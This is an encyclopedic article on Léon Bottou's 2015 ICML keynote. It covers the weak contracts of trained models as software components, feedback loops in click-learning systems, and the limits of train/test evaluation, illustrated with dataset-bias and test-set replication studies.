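# Léon Bottou's 2015 ICML keynote on the engineering and experimental method of machine learning

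## What the 2015 keynote was and the ideas it assumes

On 7 July 2015 the French computer scientist Léon Bottou gave the opening keynote of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Lille. Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by fitting a mathematical model to examples, instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Bottou claimed that machine learning disrupts software engineering, because engineers build large programs out of parts that reliably do what their makers promise, and a trained model comes with no such promise. He also claimed that the field depends on a single type of experiment, fitting a model to some of the data and counting its errors on the rest, and that this experiment is reaching its limits.

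In his slides for *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015), Bottou called the two challenges "process challenges" and distinguished them from the technical challenges his audience was used to. They concern how engineers organise their work and how researchers find out whether something is true.

### The occasion and the record

The conference booklet, ICML's *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015), lists the talk on Tuesday from 8:40 to 9:40, right after the welcome. This was the first ICML in France, and the organisers had accepted 270 of 1,037 submitted papers. The other two keynote speakers were Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University, who spoke on social interaction in online networks, and Susan Murphy of the University of Michigan, who spoke on learning treatment policies for mobile health. Only Bottou's keynote was about the state of the field itself. He also asked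 reviewers, of whom ICML had 786 that year, to demand that authors discuss the limits of their methods and to give extra credit for experiments that show those limits.

The talk has two titles. It is "Two big challenges in machine learning" on the slides and "Two high stakes challenges in machine learning" in the booklet and on ICML's web page for the keynotes. On his own page for the talk, *Two Big Challenges in Machine Learning* (2015), Bottou reprints the conference abstract nearly word for word and adds that the two challenges are related. He still lists the lecture among his most significant ones on *Talks*, a page of his website.

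The record consists of the slides, the abstract and one listener's notes. The slides don't record what Bottou said, and many have only a picture or half a sentence. The notes are a few short paragraphs in datawookie's blog post *ICML 2015 (Lille, France)* (2015), which warns readers not to quote him on notes from outside his own field. They match the slides on the second claim, including the remark that physicists and biologists have to work much harder on their experiments, but they don't mention software engineering, so of these sources only the slides and abstract cover the first half of the talk. A recording may exist, since Nuit Blanche's *Saturday Morning Videos* (2015), a blog post from that December, lists videos from the conference with a heading for the keynote speakers.

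Bottou was concerned with reliability and scientific method. He wrote on one slide that working around the engineering problem "could save billions" and working around the experimental one "could save decades". Neither the slides nor the abstract discusses regulation or catastrophic risk from AI. The abstract mentions self-driving cars once, as an example of complex software with learned parts.

### What Bottou had worked on

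By 2015 Bottou had worked on learning systems for more than two decades, much of that time at companies that used them. According to the *Biography* on his website, he was at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1991 and 1992 and at AT&T Labs from 1995 to 2002. There he worked on neural networks, which are layered functions with many adjustable parameters, and helped build a system for reading bank checks. In the late 1990s and early 2000s that system read more than a tenth of all checks in the United States.

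At NEC Laboratories, from 2002 to 2010, Bottou turned to very large datasets. His best-known result from that time is in a 2007 paper with Olivier Bousquet on learning with more data than computing time. Google Research's *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* (2018) summarises the result as showing that, in this situation, it is better to use a little computation on each of many examples than a lot on a few. Having plenty of data was an advantage in that analysis, but in the keynote Bottou also raised a concern about where the data comes from.

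The worry probably comes mostly from Bottou's time at Microsoft, where he worked from 2010 to February 2015, in part on the system that places ads next to Bing search results. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this system. A model estimates the probability that a user will click on a given ad in a given position. The system multiplies that estimate by the advertiser's bid, ranks the ads by the result, and shows the highest-ranked ones. The record of which ads users clicked becomes training data for the next version of the model, so each version's output affects the data used to train the next.

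Bottou and colleagues give an example of how badly logged data can mislead. They took three hours of Bing traffic and compared 2,000 pages with a weak top ad, meaning one the model gave a low chance of a click, with 2,000 pages with a strong one. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of the pages with a strong top ad and 6.2% of those with a weak one. When they split the pages again by the model's estimate for the second ad, the result reversed. Second ads with low estimates had a click rate of 4.8% under a strong top ad and 5.1% under a weak one, while those with high estimates had rates of 15.6% and 18.1%. The most likely explanation is that people who are searching for something to buy click more on every ad, which makes strong top ads appear to increase clicks on nearby ads when they actually draw clicks away. A new click model that took the top ad into account would probably predict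 the logged clicks more accurately, but Bottou and colleagues expected that installing it would probably lose clicks and money, because the system would respond to the new estimates by moving ads to worse positions.

An early version of the keynote's second claim appears in slides from Bottou's time at Microsoft. Bottou (2013) credited machine learning's progress to one experimental paradigm and observed that the assumption it depends on holds only when people curate their data by hand. He joined Facebook AI Research in March 2015 and presented the argument at ICML in Lille four months later.

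### How the train/test method works

To follow that argument one needs to know what the standard experiment is and why it works when it works. Take an engineer who wants a program that decides whether a photograph shows a car. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a car. (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, make the same point about the handwritten digit four.) So the engineer collects *n* photographs and labels each one. Write *x* for the pixels of a photograph and *y* for the correct label, "car" or "no car". A classifier is a function *h* that takes *x* and returns a label. Its average error on the collected photographs is

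$$R_n(h) = \frac{\text{number of photographs } i \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{n},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the pixels and the correct label of photograph number *i*. This quantity is the empirical risk. Training means searching a large family of functions for one with a low empirical risk. In practice engineers replace the count of mistakes with a smoother measure of loss, because a computer can reduce a smooth quantity step by step, but the idea is the same.

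Empirical risk is not what the engineer cares about. The program is meant for photographs that nobody has labelled yet. To express this, suppose that photographs and their labels come from some probability distribution *P*, which fixes how often each kind of picture turns up and which label goes with it. The expected risk is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[h(x) \neq y].$$

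Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody knows *P*, and the empirical risk on the training photographs can be a very poor guide to it. In the extreme case Bottou and colleagues give, a function memorises every training example, so its empirical risk is zero, but it is useless because it answers arbitrarily on everything else.

The remedy is to split the photographs at random, train on one part (the training set), and measure the average error on the other (the test set). Careful researchers split off a third part, the validation set, and use it to choose between candidate models, so that the test set doesn't influence any choice.

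Why should the error on the test set say anything about *R(h)*? By the time the test photographs come into play, *h* is fixed. Each test photograph is then a fresh draw from *P*, on which *h* errs with probability *R(h)*, and the average over *m* independent draws settles around that value as *m* grows. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says how quickly. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the test error lies within

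$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{2}{\eta}}$$

of the expected risk. With 10,000 test photographs and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1.4 percentage points. The inequality does not apply in this form to the training photographs, because the engineer picked *h* precisely for doing well on them. Theorists have other bounds for that case, which depend on how flexible the family of functions is, but Bottou and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use them directly, since holding out data is easier.

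An engineer can reliably measure a classifier's performance in an afternoon without knowing how it works inside or having a theory of what makes something a car. The method has lasted, and in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book on the shared datasets (benchmarks) that researchers use to compare their models, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

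### Where the method can fail

The reasoning above assumes that the training and test photographs are independent draws from one distribution *P*, and that the photographs the program will be given in use also follow *P*. Statisticians call examples drawn this way "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Splitting the collection at random does much to make the training and test photographs resemble each other, but it doesn't make either set resemble the photographs the program will be given in use.

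Suppose the car classifier errs on 1% of daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones, and that 5% of the collection was taken at night. The test error will be about 2.5%. If a customer then installs the program in a street camera that runs around the clock, and half its pictures are dark, the error will be 15.5%. The test set gave a good estimate of the risk under its own distribution, but the camera's pictures come from a different one. A larger test set with the same mix of photographs would only have made the 2.5% estimate more precise.

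Such a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. The camera example is a type called covariate shift, because the mix of pictures changed but the correct label for any given picture did not. Bottou discussed this case in 2013, splitting the distribution into two factors, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$. A learner has to assume that the training data describes the first factor, how labels depend on inputs, well enough. But "we cannot trust" the second factor, how often each input appears. He also pointed out that ordinary training makes the problem worse. A model that cannot get everything right will lower its average error by making its mistakes on rare inputs, and those mistakes become harmful if the inputs become common.

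Sometimes the mismatch begins when the data is collected. If the engineer took all the car pictures from dealers' advertisements, the cars will be clean, whole and well lit. This is dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. The train/test method cannot detect it, because a random split gives the training and test sets the same bias. A classifier that had learned to recognise showroom floors instead of cars would still pass the test.

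Bottou considered all of this important. One of his slides asks how to improve an application of machine learning and grades three answers with plus signs: a better algorithm gets one, better features (the measurements given to the model) get three, and better data gets six. Many of his colleagues seem to have found the whole subject odd. Nuit Blanche's *Slides #ICML2015* (2015) circulated the slides and abstract four days after the talk. In a comment on the post, a reader thanked the blog for material to use the next time someone accused him of misunderstanding the fundamentals and asked why anyone would give a model an input from outside the train/test distribution.

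### The plan of the talk

The slides fall into three parts. In the first, Bottou argues that trained models make poor software components because they offer only "weak contracts", guarantees that hold on average and for data like the test data. He argues that learning algorithms also make poor components, because each one depends on data that the other components help to produce. In the second part, he distinguishes what counts as true in mathematics, experimental science and engineering, then discusses the limits of the train/test method. The last part, "Elements of a solution", is more tentative. In it, he suggests how researchers should run and review experiments, describes some existing methods that might give models stronger contracts, and gives examples of reusing what a network has learned on one task for another.

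In the abstract, Bottou names three forces that "may terminate" the field's reliance on its one experiment. He is also tentative on the slide that closes the second part, which reads "the end of an anomaly?"

The statistics of large datasets is one of these forces. Big datasets exist because machines collect them automatically, and nobody checks that they match the conditions of use. Bottou concludes on his slide that all large-scale datasets are biased. Size also makes average error a less useful measure, because it doesn't reflect most of the benefit of extra data. In many large collections, a few items are very common and a huge number are rare. According to the 2013 slides, roughly half of all search queries are unique. Doubling such a dataset barely lowers the average error, perhaps from 8.1% to 8.01%, but it keeps increasing the number of queries the system can answer correctly.

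The field's goals have also become more ambitious. Much of its earlier work needed only a classifier that works well under a certain distribution. Researchers who want artificial intelligence want a system that recognises the concept of a car, even when the car is on a beach or upside down in a ditch. No training set will cover every such picture, and neither will a test set drawn from the same source.

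Bottou lists the engineering challenge first among the forces in his abstract, and it is the main link between the two halves of the talk. Programmers use a component in ways its maker never thought of, so they need to know how it behaves on inputs its maker never tested, and they cannot learn that from an average over a test set.

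## Why trained models make unreliable software parts

Bottou's engineering argument starts from how people build very complicated machines. According to his slides, a car has about 30,000 parts and an airplane about 3 million, counting every screw. Nobody could keep that many parts in mind in full detail, so an engineer who needs a screw picks a standard one with a known size, strength and weight, without thinking about the alloy. Engineers treat whole assemblies the same way. Bottou calls this abstraction, or "thinking with the specifications instead of the details".

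An abstraction "leaks" when the details it hides turn out to matter. For example, an engine's cooling assembly can heat up and cool down in complicated ways, and engineers have to budget cost and weight across the whole machine. Each leak forces someone to look inside a part, which limits how complex a machine can get.

Mathematical abstractions don't leak, since a mathematician can use a theorem without rereading its proof. Programs come close, because a programmer can rely on a component's contract (its specified behavior for any permitted input) without reading its code. In practice software also leaks, for example when a component is too slow, but it leaks less than machinery does, and Bottou links this to how large software has grown. He gives 40 million lines of code for Microsoft Office and 400 million for Debian, a free operating system. As he notes, lines of code and screws are different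 units, so the figures illustrate his claim more than they prove it.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

A contract needs a specification, and some tasks don't have one. Bottou took his example of a task with a specification from *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book about an early learning machine. He had reread it for another talk in 2015, as he recounts in *Foreword* (Bottou, 2017), written for a new edition of the book.

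The task is to decide whether a shape is connected, meaning all in one piece. A perceptron adds up the weighted outputs of many detectors, and its "order" is the largest number of pixels that any one detector depends on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron of small order cannot decide connectedness. A simple program can do it by starting at any black pixel, marking the black pixels next to it, then marking their black neighbours, and so on until it finds no more. If any black pixel remains unmarked, the shape has more than one piece. The program provably works for every picture, which gives it a clear contract.

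Funding agencies took the book to mean that perceptrons don't work, according to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*. Bottou drew a different lesson from it. After the connectedness puzzle, he showed drawings of a mouse and a piece of cheese, which people tell apart at a glance. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "mousiness", so nobody can prove that a program detects it. Programmers can either write rules of thumb or collect pictures and train a model. More data makes the rules harder to write and the training more effective, so learning has a growing advantage on tasks that have no specification.

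Even these tasks can have partial specifications. A programmer can require, and test, that a mouse detector gives the same answer when the picture moves one pixel to the left. But a detector could meet many such requirements and still misidentify every mouse as cheese.

### What a weak contract promises

Bottou made up a product called DeepVisotron that "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors". A typical recogniser makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same picture, so running it again doesn't help. The 1% is an average over a particular test set. Suppose the recogniser fails on every picture of some rare kind that makes up half a percent of the test set. The advertised claim can still be true, but a programmer whose application only sends pictures of that kind will get nothing but errors.

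The difference from an ordinary contract is easy to write down. Let *A* be the set of lists that a sorting routine *s* accepts. Its contract covers each of them:

$$\text{for every } x \in A,\quad s(x) \text{ is } x \text{ in sorted order.}$$

For a recogniser *h*, the advertisement covers only an average over the distribution *P* behind the test set:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[h(x) \neq y] < 0.01.$$

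This is Bottou's "weak contract". It guarantees nothing about any single picture, and it no longer holds when the pictures come from a different distribution. On his slides, a smart programmer makes "an inventive use" of the sorting routine and the recogniser. The program with the sorting routine works because the routine can sort even strange data, but the one with the recogniser fails because the recogniser outputs nonsense when given pictures that don't resemble the test pictures.

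Ordinary software also has bugs, but when a sorting routine fails, a programmer can show its author the list it failed on as proof that the routine broke its contract. A recogniser that fails on an odd picture hasn't broken any contract, and there may be no bug to fix. Screws are perhaps a fairer comparison, since some of them fail too, but a screw's specification gives its limits in terms a buyer can measure, such as load. Programmers have no equally dependable way to measure whether a stream of pictures is close enough to a test set.

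Accuracy can drop sharply even when the new data looks similar. Jacob Steinhardt made much the same engineering argument as Bottou's in his 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He gave the example of a classifier that picks out names in text, which had 92% accuracy on one dataset and 58% on another that was superficially similar.

AI safety researchers took up Bottou's version the following year. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 list of open problems in preventing AI accidents, describes two viewpoints that some of its authors had found especially helpful for thinking about distribution shift. One is counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened if the world had been different, for which the paper cites Bottou's work on advertising systems among other sources. The other is machine learning "with contracts",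 for which it cites his keynote. The paper calls for "weaker contracts" and Bottou's slides call for "stronger contracts", but the aim is the same, because "weaker" refers to the requirements on a component's input, and a component with fewer such requirements gives its user a stronger guarantee.

### When a system shapes its own training data

Bottou writes on his slide that collecting new data and retraining, the obvious remedy for a lapsed contract, "may help … or may not!" One reason it may not help is that a learning algorithm inside a larger system often trains on data that the system has shaped.

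His example is a website that shows a list of items, such as search results or ads, and learns from the clicks. A common model splits the probability of a click into two factors:

$$P(\text{click}) = F(\text{position}) \times G(\text{context}, \text{item}).$$

*F* describes how much attention each position gets, and *G* how appealing the item is in that context, for instance for a certain type of search. The split is convenient because both factors are easy to estimate and the system can sort items from most to least appealing. It is also slightly wrong, because the effect of position depends on the context too. Bottou notes that all machine learning models are incorrect and that a wrong model should only make performance a little worse. He then asks how bad things can get.

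His example has two positions and two contexts. In context C1, the true position effects are 0.8 for the top and 0.2 for the bottom. In C2 they are 0.6 and 0.4. Each context has one item with a true appeal of 0.12 and another with 0.10. The model has a single position curve for both contexts, and Bottou describes the curve only as "intermediate". Suppose the curve is fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the system re-estimates each item's appeal from its latest placement by dividing the item's click rate by the model's position effect.

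If the better item is on top in C1, users click on it at a rate of 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, and the system estimates its appeal as 0.096 / 0.7 = 0.137. The other cases work the same way:

| Context | Item on top | Estimated appeal, top item | Estimated appeal, bottom item | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | better | 0.137 | 0.067 | same order |
| C1 | worse | 0.114 | 0.080 | same order |
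| C2 | better | 0.103 | 0.133 | order flips |
| C2 | worse | 0.086 | 0.160 | order flips |

In C1, whichever item is on top looks better than it is and stays there. The bottom item would need to be more than 1.7 times as appealing as the top one to displace it. If the system starts with the wrong order, it gets 0.104 clicks per page instead of 0.116, a loss of about 10%, and retraining this way won't fix it. In C2, the top item always looks worse than it is, so the two items swap places at every retraining. This loses fewer clicks, about 2% on average.

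Showing the two items in random order on some pages would solve the problem. Each item would then appear equally often in each position, so the error in the curve would distort both estimates by the same factor and the better item would get the higher estimate. Systems that learn from clicks often do something like this, which engineers call exploration. Bottou's next example shows how another part of the system can ruin it.

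### The red team and the blue team

Two teams work on the same web page. The red team's code selects content to recommend. It can only evaluate items it has shown often enough, so it occasionally shows a random item. Many of these random items do badly, but without them the system could not discover the most relevant content.

The blue team's code chooses fonts and colours for everything on the page to emphasise what users will like. Its own click model soon learns that some of the red team's recommendations aren't very good, so the code shows them in a smaller font.

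Users then have even less reason to click on the random items. The red team analyses its exploration data, finds little to improve, and cuts back on exploration. When it tries new features in its click model, performance gets worse in randomised tests, presumably because the new model picks different items and the blue code prints those small. The red team concludes that it got the model right the first time.

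Neither team was careless. The red team even ran randomised experiments, the standard protection against misleading logs. But it randomised only which items users saw, while the blue team's code decided how prominent each item looked.

### Is this just ordinary coupling?

Programmers have long known that components can depend on each other in hidden ways, which they call coupling. On one slide, Bottou raises the objection that the two teams needed a better interface and a more attentive manager, and he answers that micro-management doesn't scale. His slides don't include measurements of the harm or a documented failure, though, and both of his examples are hypothetical.

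Engineers at Google had reported similar problems from experience before Bottou's keynote in July 2015. The workshop paper *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) warned that learned components are quick to build but can bring massive maintenance costs. Technical debt is a programmer's term for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. The longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), includes a case very close to Bottou's two teams. One system selects the products on a web page, another selects the reviews, and each changes the clicks that the other learns from. The Google engineers also share Bottou's premise that people need machine learning exactly where they can't express the desired behaviour in code. Bottou added an explanation of these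 problems in terms of contracts.

Sculley and colleagues suggest ordinary engineering remedies. Teams can restrict who may use a model's output, freeze a version of it so that it doesn't change without warning, and monitor the running system, for example by comparing predicted labels with observed ones.

Monitoring of this kind would catch the click problem in C2 but not in C1. In C2, after the worse item moves to the top, the model predicts that 9.3% of users will click on it and only 6% do, which could trigger an alarm. In C1, where the worse item is stuck on top, the model predicts 8% and the actual rate is 8%. All its predictions about the pages as shown are correct, but the system still loses a tenth of its clicks because the model's implied prediction for the order that nobody sees is wrong.

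Later evidence from practitioners suggests that Bottou was right that trained models bring new problems to software engineering, but that many of the problems are familiar. Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, reviewed 42 articles, interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects. They found that traditional problems such as coupling still matter a great deal in systems with learned components, alongside new ones such as the need to keep retraining. The practitioners also considered the published solutions incomplete.

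Interfaces help with a different part of the problem, the misuse of machine learning libraries. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 413 contracts for four popular libraries from questions on Stack Overflow. Most restrict a single argument or the order of calls, such as a rule that a programmer must train a model before using it to make predictions. A computer can enforce such rules, and they prevent bugs. But a program can follow all of them and still mislabel a picture, and Khairunnesa and colleagues did not set out to check how reliable the models are.

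### Stronger contracts for ordinary code

Language models now write much of the software that other programs depend on, so the question of contracts comes up again. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) proposes that people and AI agents build programs only from certified modules, each with a reviewed history and an explicit interface contract. The language model would choose and connect the modules, and its weak contract would matter less because theirs are strong. The combined program could still do the wrong thing, and Enyedi lists safe composition as an open problem.

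Enyedi also considers full mathematical verification too expensive for the vast majority of modules. That judgement may already be out of date, because language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software.

A language model has only a weak contract itself, but this doesn't weaken the proofs, because an ordinary program checks each one and rejects any that are wrong. The method depends on someone being able to state what the software should do, so it can make contracts easier to establish for tasks like connectedness but not for ones like "mousiness".

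### Sharing features instead of finished models

For those tasks, Bottou suggested taking the internal measurements that a network has learned on one task and training a small new model on top of them for another. His slides call these measurements "task specific trained features" and rate this option "nearly as good" as rerunning the original training, which is possible only if the data and equipment are available. A programmer can also reuse the finished model, but its contract is weak.

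One of his examples is a system to recognise a million people by their faces. Nobody can get many labelled photographs of each person. It's much easier to train a network to judge whether two faces belong to the same person, because the labels take almost no effort to get. Two faces in one picture usually belong to different people, and two faces in successive video frames often belong to the same person. The features the network learns from this task then help with recognising individuals. In another example, features learned on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, improve object recognition on a collection of only about 10,000 images.

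Sharing features avoids much of the contract problem. The supplier doesn't have to promise any accuracy, since the user trains the last step on their own data and measures the errors there. The user still gets only a weak contract, but it is based on pictures from their own application.

This part of the talk has aged well, since developers now routinely adapt large pretrained models, often called foundation models, to their own tasks. On the web page for another 2015 talk, *Perceptrons Revisited*, Bottou (2015) describes a section on building on the work of others as "anticipating foundation models". He added that description after April 2022, when the page didn't yet include it.

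Many developers now skip training, however. They send instructions to a finished language model and use its output, the option Bottou considered problematic. Unless they collect their own test data, they have only the supplier's results on the supplier's tests. They also depend on the supplier not changing the model. Sculley and colleagues warned that even improving an upstream model can harm the systems that use it, because those systems may have adapted to its old mistakes.

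## What a test set can and cannot show

Bottou begins the second part of his talk by asking, in a question he attributes to Minsky and Papert, whether the field is an exact science, like mathematics, or an empirical one, like physics. He answers that machine learning is both, and a branch of engineering as well. Each of the three has its own method for establishing what is true.

### Three kinds of truth

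In an exact science, a theorem is true forever once somebody has proved it. In an experimental science, a fact is true when others can replicate it, and a theory is true as long as it predicts the facts, so new facts can overturn it. In engineering, a claim is true when the artifact works, meaning it fulfils a contract. Machine learning has theorems about learning algorithms, papers full of experiments, and products that people use.

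Bottou has no objection to this "as long as we don't mix the genres". One of his examples of mixing is "This is NP-complete, therefore this experiment is wrong." Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every input. But a program may still be fast on the inputs that come up in practice, so a theorem about the worst case doesn't refute an experiment on those inputs.

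His other example is "My software works really well, therefore my theory is true." This reasoning would have failed in a case from OpenAI, where researchers trained a language model to write better summaries and, in the same paper, gave an exact formula for how much a model's output changes when one keeps only the best of several attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that the formula turned out to be only a loose upper bound. The summaries were still good, but their quality was not evidence for the formula.

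Some tasks, such as detecting mice, have no specification, so no one can prove that a program does them correctly. The only way to find out is to test the program.

### One kind of experiment

Bottou complains that machine learning researchers nearly always test their ideas in the same way, which is unusual for an experimental science. They can simply split a dataset into training and test sets, whereas a biologist has to design an experiment for each question and then work out what the result means.

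The field got this habit partly from DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the early work on AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how early AI researchers promised to solve problems like translation within months or years and never came close. In 1966 Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. DARPA needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress, so in the late 1980s it began to set narrow tasks with public training data and a held-back test set.

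Bottou agrees that the train/test method made experiments easier and helped the field advance quickly. But he objects that nobody can check the data by hand once there are a billion pictures.

### Evidence that datasets are biased

His conclusion that all large-scale datasets are biased is hard to test directly, because comparing a dataset with the visual world would require a faithful sample of that world, which would be another dataset. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which Bottou cites on his slides, compares datasets with each other instead.

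Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took six image collections that contained labelled cars. For each collection, they trained a standard classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, then tested it on pictures from all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is out of 100 and is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on test pictures from their own collection and 27.5 on pictures from the other five.

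The car classifier that scored highest on its own collection dropped the most when tested on the others. It was trained on Caltech-101, where most cars appear from the side, and its score fell from 96.9 to 26.7. The one trained on PASCAL, a more varied collection, fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. However, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections than on ImageNet, mainly because two of them were easy.

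Torralba and Efros also trained a program to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing.

These collections were small by later standards, but a network can also tell larger and more varied ones apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three huge collections from the internet, using a million training pictures from each. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. When they instead split a single collection at random into pretend "datasets", the network memorised the training pictures but learned nothing that worked on new ones.

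Some of the differences are easy to explain. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), one of the three collections comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr and has many outdoor scenes and people. Another has few objects per picture, possibly because its makers filtered for pictures that resemble ImageNet.

If three collections all differ from each other, at most one of them can match the world, so this is good evidence for Bottou's claim. But it doesn't show how much the bias hurts performance, since a network can recognise a dataset by features that are irrelevant to the task.

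### Concepts and distributions

Bottou argues that even a perfectly representative dataset would not be enough, because AI researchers want a classifier that recognises a concept, and "concepts exist independently of the pattern distribution". He shows typical ImageNet pictures of cars next to pictures of cars in odd places and asks whether a car is "less of a car because the context is wrong".

He adds that a system that recognises a concept fulfils a stronger contract than one that works well under a single distribution. One way to write the stronger promise is to require a low error under every distribution *Q* in a large family $\mathcal{Q}$, with cars on roads, on beaches and in ditches:

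$$\text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q},\quad \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[h(x) \neq y] < 0.01.$$

Any test of a concept is still a set of pictures, and therefore a sample from some distribution. Testers can choose pictures that are as varied as possible and report the result for the worst group instead of the average. But they cannot list every setting in advance, so the promise will always cover more settings than the test.

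Bottou gives three more cases under the heading "Concepts ≠ Statistics". One is detecting people making a phone call. He doesn't explain the example, but presumably a classifier can do well by looking for a phone near a person, which usually accompanies a call but doesn't always mean there is one. Another comes from a 2015 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who generated pictures that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Such pictures practically never occur in a test set, so they don't affect the test error.

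The last case is image captioning. In 2014 eight groups independently published systems that describe a picture in a sentence. Some of these systems beat humans on BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a caption shares with captions that people wrote. Someone who describes the picture correctly in unusual words gets a low score, and a program may get a high one by copying a caption from a similar picture. Better data wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the scoring rule.

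ImageNet's own contest had a scoring problem too. A program could make five guesses per picture and was counted right if one matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none, even if the picture showed a dog sitting on a street and all five guesses were plausible.

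### Rebuilding the test sets

In the years after the talk, researchers worried most about a different weakness, the repeated use of the same test sets. The usual guarantee for a test set assumes that nobody used it to choose the model, but thousands of researchers had tuned their models on the same few test sets for years. Those models might have scored well mainly because they had been tuned to those particular pictures.

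Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

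The models' ranking hardly changed, however. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Later models would have gained little on the new pictures if researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

They then made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all correctly labelled and drawn from the same pool of pictures. The versions differed in how often the paid labellers had agreed that a picture showed the object. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement. This strongly supports Bottou, because a detail of data cleaning that few users would hear about changed the result by about 14 points.

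Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the new pictures to the old. With only a few labellers per picture, some pictures look clearer than they are by chance, so selecting on those votes lets in too many hard ones. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. The correction makes the models look better, but it means that a subtle selection error caused about eight points of the drop.

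Bottou also worked on this question. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, originally had 60,000 test digits, but its makers released only 10,000 and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the government collection that MNIST came from. This was a cleaner experiment than rebuilding ImageNet, because the lost digits belonged to the same test set and nobody had tuned a model on them.

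Error rates were slightly higher on the lost digits than on the old test set. A classic network went from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model tested went from 0.24% to 0.32%. But that model was still the best, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets.

Yadav and Bottou attribute this to researchers comparing models on the same digits. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. The usual error bars, about 0.3 percentage points either way, overlap. But suppose also that the weaker classifier alone misclassifies 40 digits and the stronger one alone misclassifies 10. Only these digits affect the comparison, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be luck. Even after a standard correction for repeated use of the test set, the conclusion holds with 95% confidence across as many as 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, the error bar for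 a single classifier's error rate grows to half a percentage point after only 50 experiments.

They concluded that a shifting data distribution is "far more dangerous" than overusing a test set that has the right distribution. Four years after the keynote, Bottou had found that overusing test sets was only a minor flaw of the method, but the problem of shifting distributions, which he had stressed in Lille, remained.

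### What rankings are good for

Hardt uses this difference between scores and rankings to defend benchmarks. He accepts that accuracy doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but argues that the ranking of models is the real knowledge the field gains from a benchmark. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether rankings carry over to a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new dataset, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

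This is a serious reply to Bottou's claim that the train/test method is reaching its limits. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and the new designs also did better on other pictures. In 2024, two researchers shared a Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for predicting protein structures. The train/test method was still far from its limits in 2015 as a way to decide which of two methods is better.

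A ranking is less useful to someone who has to rely on the system. The owner of a street camera needs to know how often it will be wrong at night, and can't learn that from a ranking, even if the camera is the best available.

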